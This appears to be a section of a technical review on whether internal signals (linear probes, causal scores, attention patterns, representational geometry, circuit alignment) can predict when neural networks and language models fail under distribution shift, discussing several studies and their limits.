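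The study covered 16 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In the 14 that made enough mistakes to measure, a linear probe found the right word in an average of 32% of the cases the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight words. When the researchers changed only which noun the prompt asked about, the probe's answer tended to change to match, so the probe wasn't just picking out words that appeared in the prompt.

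Each answer's score is the probe's confidence, made negative if the probe and the model disagree. If the probe is 80% confident, for example, the score is 0.8 if their answers match and −0.8 if they don't. Averaged over all 16 models, the AUROC of this score was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence. Without the sign, the probe's confidence was only 0.003 better, an insignificant difference. A probe can be confident because it has found the right answer, even when the model has given a different one.

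Ravulapalli and colleagues then froze the probes and tested six models on prompts with new words, new distracting text or a different amount of it. The score beat the model's confidence for every model under each of these shifts, by 0.100 on average, compared with 0.120 in the training domain. With two shifts at once, the average lead fell to 0.07. Five models still had a positive lead. For OLMoE-1B-7B, which had the smallest lead in the training domain, the lead fell to −0.081 for one pair of shifts and −0.149 for the other.

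These probes may have transferred better than those of Stacey and colleagues because reading a word from the activations is more stable than reading correctness. But the shifts were also milder, since the task was always the same and had one-word answers, whereas Stacey and colleagues moved probes between question answering and summarisation.

Ravulapalli and colleagues chose which layer to read by the probe's accuracy, not by the layer's effect on the answer, but they also tested whether what the probe read could affect the answer. When the probe and the model disagreed, they shifted the activations towards the probe's answer. This raised accuracy in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average. Random shifts of the same size corrected far fewer mistakes. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, however, even shifting the activations towards the known right answer corrected only 18% of mistakes,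 so the activations at that layer had limited effect on the output.

### Has anyone compared causal and information-based scores directly?

None of these studies compares a causal score with epistemic uncertainty, mutual information or description length under the same shift. Most of their baselines are confidence and ordinary probes, so outperforming those baselines doesn't show that causal scores are better than information-based ones.

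The nearest comparison is in the code study, which included EigenScore. This score measures how far a model's activations spread out when it writes several programs for the same problem, using the log-determinant of their covariance matrix. A wide spread suggests uncertainty about how to solve the problem. The log-determinant is closely related to the expansion term in the coding-rate objective, and it determines the entropy of a Gaussian distribution.

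Campos and colleagues tested how well each score predicted which problems a model would solve. A problem counted as solved if at least half of the model's programs passed the tests. Under language shift, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.528 for Qwen3-Coder, compared with 0.838 for value probing and 0.831 for counterfactual simulation. But plain confidence scored 0.775 and an ordinary correctness probe 0.803, so causal role doesn't explain most of the gap. The causal methods also train on programs whose correctness is known, while EigenScore uses no labels. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than EigenScore under language shift. Under the shift from puzzles to practical tasks, EigenScore did slightly better than both causal methods for Qwen3-Coder and clearly worse for gpt-oss.

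On the memory task, the probe-based score was ahead of the entropy of the model's predicted answer by only 0.025 AUROC on average, with a 95% interval from −0.025 to 0.078. For the shifted prompts, Ravulapalli and colleagues report only the score's lead over confidence, so it is unclear whether entropy would have come as close there.

The evidence therefore supports using causal role to decide where in a network to look for predictors of correctness, at least when the task's algorithm is known and stays correct in the new domain. It doesn't establish that causal scores are better than information-based ones in general, and a pattern can predict failure without contributing to the behaviour.

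Huang and colleagues' tasks would suit a direct comparison with semantic entropy, because one could calculate it on the same prompts without knowing the algorithm. The test should also include errors caused by a firmly encoded wrong value, like the background in Waterbirds, because both methods could miss them.

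## Can patterns and geometry seen in the training domain forecast failure?

Causal scores require researchers to intervene in a network and to know roughly how it solves the task. A less demanding approach is to train many networks, record what happens inside each one on training-domain data, observe which ones fail in a new domain, and look in the recordings for a sign that distinguishes the networks that failed. The sign needn't cause the failure, just as a blood marker can predict a disease without causing it.

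### Attention patterns in small transformers

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They used 270 small transformers and the same bracket task as Wang and Murfet, in which the Nested and Equal-Count rules both fit the training data perfectly. The new domain consists of 1,000 strings such as "())(", which only the Nested rule classifies correctly.

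The networks had one to three layers and differed in the number of attention heads, weight decay, initial weights and the order of the training examples. All reached at least 99% accuracy in the training domain. On the new strings, 66 networks got every answer wrong, as Equal-Count predicts, and 28 got at least 90% right.

Another 18 networks, all with one layer and no weight decay, accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket. This rule gets about half of the badly formed training strings wrong, so the networks can't have relied on it in the training domain. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training and the networks learned to suppress it on training-domain strings but not on others. If so, a network's answers in the training domain don't reveal every rule it will use elsewhere.

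An attention head gives each earlier position in a string a weight, and combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Li and colleagues examined the weights at the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position j. A position is a violation if o(j) < c(j), because a bracket has closed that never opened. A head tracks violations on a string if there is a threshold t such that its weight a(j) satisfies

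a(j) ≥ t exactly when o(j) < c(j),

or if the same holds with the larger weights on the positions that aren't violations. In "())", only the last position is a violation, so weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 meet the condition. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

The one-layer networks had no hierarchical heads and never learned Nested. Of the deeper networks that had a hierarchical head on training-domain strings, 96% got more than half of the new strings right. However, 32% of the deeper networks that did this well had no such head, so checking for one would have missed them.

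Li and colleagues also tested predictors on held-out networks. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for identifying which of these networks follow Nested.

| Predictor | Familiar training settings | Unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Summary statistics of the attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The middle column shows results for predictors fitted on 150 randomly chosen networks and tested on the other 120. The last column shows results when every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay was held out for testing. When the predictors had been fitted on networks with the same settings, the settings alone predicted a network's rule better than its attention patterns did. When the combination was new, the settings were almost useless, but the attention patterns still had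 some predictive value.

The second task avoids this competition from training settings. Li and colleagues studied 79 larger transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn statements into questions. For example, "My cat does see the birds that do sing" becomes "Does my cat see the birds that do sing?" In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gives the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary verb, but the two rules give different questions for "My cat who doesn't sleep does purr."

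The sign was an attention head in the first three layers that put more than 20% of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of training-domain sentences. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on the new sentences, compared with about 40% of the other 20 networks, a rate inferred from the published figures. The AUROC was a modest 0.76, but the networks differed essentially only in their random seeds, so their settings could not have predicted which ones would follow the rule.

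### A pattern can suppress the rule it predicts

Li and colleagues tested whether the hierarchical heads help a network apply Nested by replacing all of its attention weights with equal weights on every earlier position. Accuracy on the new strings fell in networks whose heads always favoured violations. But most hierarchical heads are "sign-matching", meaning that they favour violations only if the string's last position is a violation, and otherwise favour the other positions. In networks with these heads, the same change raised accuracy. Sign-matching heads were more common in networks that followed Nested, yet they made those networks follow it less closely. Li and colleagues got similar results when they equalised the weights in one head at a time, or replaced them with the head's average pattern.

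The suppression appears when heads are classified by their behaviour on the new strings, but a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching in the training domain switched to favouring violations on those strings. When Li and colleagues classified heads by training-domain behaviour, removing attention tended to lower accuracy for both types. The bracket experiment therefore doesn't cleanly show that a pattern visible in the training domain suppresses the rule it forecasts.

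The question task gives a clearer example of prediction without causation. Removing the predictive heads changed average accuracy on the new sentences by less than one percentage point, and all the networks kept perfect accuracy in the training domain. Li and colleagues call the suppression result "a proof of existence" rather than a general finding.

A pattern can predict a rule without supporting it if learning the rule tends to produce the pattern as a side effect. Li and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the sign-matching heads. The other is that the heads malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

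These results refute the claim that only causal features can forecast behaviour, but they don't conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that causal variables are better at flagging one model's wrong answers. Li and colleagues compare whole networks, and a side effect of learning a rule could be used to identify which networks learned it, even if it can't be used to identify which of a single network's answers are wrong.

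The experiment also shows a weakness in causal tests that use only training-domain data. Removing attention lowered accuracy on that data by 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new strings. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. Other parts of a network may compensate for the missing attention on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones.

### The shape of a class

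The hierarchical heads are specific to tasks with a known nested structure. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general sign of failure in image networks. An object manifold is the cloud of a network's activations for images of one class, including the points between them. Chou and colleagues used the activations just before the final classifier.

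They measure how easy the classes are to separate by projecting the manifolds onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. N_crit is the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear classifier can still separate them at least half the time, so a lower value means easier separation. For P classes,

N_crit = P × D / [Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)].

- D, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which a class varies, counting the variation that matters for separating classes.
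- R, the effective radius, is the size of this variation relative to the distance of the class's centre from the origin.
- Ψ, the effective utility, lies between 0 and 1. It is low when the images of a class have become more alike inside the network without making the classes much easier to separate.

With two classes, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, reducing the effective dimension from 10 to 5 lowers N_crit from 11.1 to 5.6. A lower dimension therefore makes the training classes easier to separate.

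To calculate the three measures, one picks a random direction t and finds the point s in each manifold that matters most for separating the classes along it. This anchor point is the sum of the manifold's average anchor point, s₀, and a deviation from it, s₁. For a single manifold, let

a = (t·s)²/|s|², b = (t·s₁)²/|s₁|², c = (t·s₁)²/(|s₀|² + |s₁|²).

If ā, b̄ and c̄ are the averages of these over many random directions, then

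D = b̄/P, R = √[c̄/(b̄ − c̄)] and Ψ = c̄/ā.

Substituting them into the earlier formula gives N_crit = ā. With several classes, matrices replace the vectors, so the measures also reflect how the classes align with one another.

Chou and colleagues compared these with simpler measures. If the λ are the variances along a class's principal directions, the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², measures how many of those directions carry much of the variance. Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. The numerical rank is the number of directions whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest. A third measure, based on neural collapse (the tendency of each class to shrink towards a single point), divides the variation within classes by the variation between them.

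### Overcompressed manifolds and new classes

Chou and colleagues trained networks from five families, including ResNet and VGG, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They varied the optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and random seed. Every network had over 99% accuracy on the training images and between 88% and 95% on the test images. They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its representations to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

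Networks with a higher effective dimension, effective utility or participation ratio on CIFAR-10 consistently did better on the new classes. The association held across architectures, network sizes and optimisers, and when the new classes came from ImageNet. Training-domain accuracy and sparsity correlated weakly and inconsistently with accuracy on the new classes. The neural collapse measure was also less consistent. Numerical rank was a good predictor in most settings, but not, for example, for one VGG network trained with ordinary gradient descent.

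Chou and colleagues interpret low dimension and low utility as overspecialisation. A network can separate ten classes with a few features and compress the others, but it may need those compressed features to separate a hundred other classes. This goes against the hope behind the information bottleneck that compression makes a network more reliable. Zhang and Bottou found that weight decay helped on CIFAR-10 but hurt on CIFAR-100, which fits this interpretation.

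What changes in the new domain largely explains the conflict. When the classes are new, a feature that was redundant in training may become essential. When the classes stay the same but a spurious association reverses, a network should discard the spurious feature. In the two-feature model, an encoder that reads C maps each class to one point. An encoder that reads S maps 5% of each class to the other class's point, so its manifolds are less compressed. Preferring the less compressed network would therefore select the encoder that reads S, which fails after the reversal.

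Chou and colleagues ran only one test of whether a network's own predictions stay correct. It kept the classes unchanged and used CIFAR-10 images with added noise, fog, pixelation and other corruptions. Training-domain accuracy was the best predictor, though not in every case, and the association with manifold compression did not hold. Their tests on new classes measure how useful the representation is to a classifier trained with new labels, as does Zhang and Bottou's species task.

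More dimensions aren't always better, even for new classes. Untrained networks have high-dimensional manifolds and generalise badly, so the comparison makes sense only between networks with similar training-domain accuracy. The direction of the association between geometry and accuracy may also vary. *Neural Coherence* (2025) reports that the average inner product of representations had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on new tasks for one network and dataset, but a positive one in other settings. In another setting, only the spread of the representations was strongly related to accuracy.

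### Choosing between pretrained networks

Chou and colleagues then applied their finding to 20 architectures trained on ImageNet, each available with two sets of weights, v1 and v2. The v2 weights are more accurate on ImageNet. They predicted that the set with clearly higher effective dimension and utility would do better with new linear classifiers on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. They made no prediction when the differences were within measurement error.

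In one network, RegNet_Y 1.6GF, effective dimension was 11.1 with v1 and 8.6 with v2. From v1 to v2, ImageNet accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.9%, but accuracy at recognising aircraft types fell from 42.8% to 25.9%, as expected from the geometry.

The published results include predictions for 14 architectures, giving 126 comparisons. The table also includes two simpler rules, calculated here from the same published accuracies.

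| Rule for choosing the weights | Correct out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Higher effective dimension and utility | 92 (73%) |
| Always v1 | 85 (67%) |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy | 40 (32%) |

Chou and colleagues report 37% for ImageNet accuracy, which matches 67 correct out of all 180 comparisons, including those where the geometric markers gave no prediction. On either count, the markers did about twice as well. But they favoured v1 for 13 of the 14 architectures, so their predictions were almost the same as always choosing v1. Their entire advantage over that rule comes from WideResNet, where they favoured v2 and were correct on eight of the nine datasets.

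Other geometric markers, alone or in pairs, were right 62% to 76% of the time, so effective dimension and utility are not uniquely predictive. Chou and colleagues say they did not aim to find the single best marker. The advantage also faded when they retrained the whole network on a new dataset instead of just a linear classifier, with both sets of weights reaching similar accuracy, though v1 sometimes learned faster.

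### Is geometric compression the same as information compression?

Chou and colleagues didn't measure the mutual information I(x;z), which would have been infinite in their deterministic networks.

Suppose a class varies equally in ten directions, so its participation ratio is 10. If the network shrinks nine of them to a tenth of their size, the ratio falls to 1.2, but no information is lost because the next layer can restore the original values by multiplying. Adding random noise to all ten directions, each with the variance of the unshrunk one, then raises the ratio to 9.3 and reduces information about the input. Geometric compression can therefore decrease while information compression increases.

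Adilova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model in which either tight clusters or strong noise gave low mutual information, but only tight clusters registered as neural collapse. The two kinds of compression didn't go together in their trained networks either. This is a problem for studies that substitute one for the other, such as *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which uses geometric proxies because mutual information is hard to estimate. Such proxies may predict generalisation, but that wouldn't be evidence about I(x;z).

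### Where the predictive information comes from

Training-domain statistics can't determine which of two features is stable, and neither study overturns this. A hierarchical head indicates which rule a network follows, but not whether that rule is right. If the task had been to check for equal counts, the same heads would have identified the networks that fail. A score that picks out networks following Nested with an AUROC of 0.85 has an AUROC of 0.15 for picking out the rest.

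The predictors also depend on data from outside the training domain. When Li and colleagues decided which attention patterns to look for, they already knew the Nested rule and had seen how their networks classified the omitted strings. Chou and colleagues learned that high dimension is a good sign by testing CIFAR-10 networks on new classes. Researchers can then apply such a predictor to another network without testing that network in the new domain, but finding the predictor required testing other networks there.

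Suppose we train 100 networks on Waterbirds-100%, where bird and background always match. By chance, half learn the bird and half learn the background, and those that learn the background happen to have lower-dimensional manifolds. Testing all 100 on mismatched images would show that low dimension correlates with failure, and we could use this to choose among the next 100 networks trained the same way. But we would choose the wrong networks by this rule if the birds became unrecognisable while the backgrounds stayed informative, because the networks that rely on the background would then be the reliable ones.

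Such a predictor learns a pattern specific to one training procedure and one kind of shift. That can be useful to a company that retrains the same network every month, provided the next shift resembles earlier ones. Lee and colleagues warn that spurious correlations may not be visible in geometry, and that different geometric changes can be consistent with the same failure. They suggest using geometry to design tests. For instance, if a translation model represents gender and profession in entangled directions, an evaluator could test it on sentences about female doctors before anyone has reported a bias.

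### New architectures and new shifts

The existing tests suggest that these predictors work better across some changes of network than across changes of task. In Li and colleagues' tests, the AUROC of the hierarchical-head rule fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when they moved to unfamiliar training settings. They also trained LSTMs, an older network type that processes a string one symbol at a time. All the LSTMs got more than 60% of the new strings right, but the rule doesn't apply to them because they have no attention heads of this kind.

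Chou and colleagues discovered their markers in convolutional networks. The markers were right in 80 of 99 comparisons on pretrained convolutional networks, but in only 12 of 27 on vision transformers. For the largest transformer, effective dimension fell from 9.9 with v1 to 8.3 with v2, but accuracy on the species dataset rose from 60% to 70%. With only three vision transformers, it's hard to say whether the architecture or the training explains the failure. Neither set of tests reverses the association between background and label.

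*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* tests a score on 48 networks that span four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation. For each class, the method extracts a circuit, the part of the network that does most to produce the answer, and compares circuits between training domains. If S_ij is the similarity of class i's circuit in one domain to class j's in another, the score for k classes is

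(1/k) Σ S_ii − [1/(k(k−1))] Σ_{i≠j} S_ij.

The score is the average same-class similarity minus the average different-class similarity. For example, with two classes, if the same-class similarities are 0.9 and 0.8 and the different-class similarities are 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. A high score means that the network processes a class similarly in each domain without confusing it with other classes.

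On PACS, whose domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a style left out of training, compared with 0.73 for training-domain accuracy. The score also ranked different architectures well when the training objective was the same. But these results used three training domains. With only one, the correlations fell to between about 0.39 and 0.52 across the datasets and versions of the score, since there was no second domain to compare the circuits with. This fits the argument that having several domains provides extra information. The theoretical guarantee for the rankings assumes that the training domains are a random sample from the same population as the new ones, so it doesn't cover a shift unlike any seen before.

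*Divergent Paths* (2026) separates a change of model from a change of task more directly, although it uses records of language-model agents' actions rather than their activations. It trains a predictor to determine from these records whether an agent succeeded. For agents based on a model not seen in training, the average AUROC was 0.795 after training on one other model's records and 0.835 after training on two, compared with about 0.86 when the model had been seen in training. On benchmarks not seen in training, the predictor did no better than an untrained encoder, regardless of how many records it was trained on.
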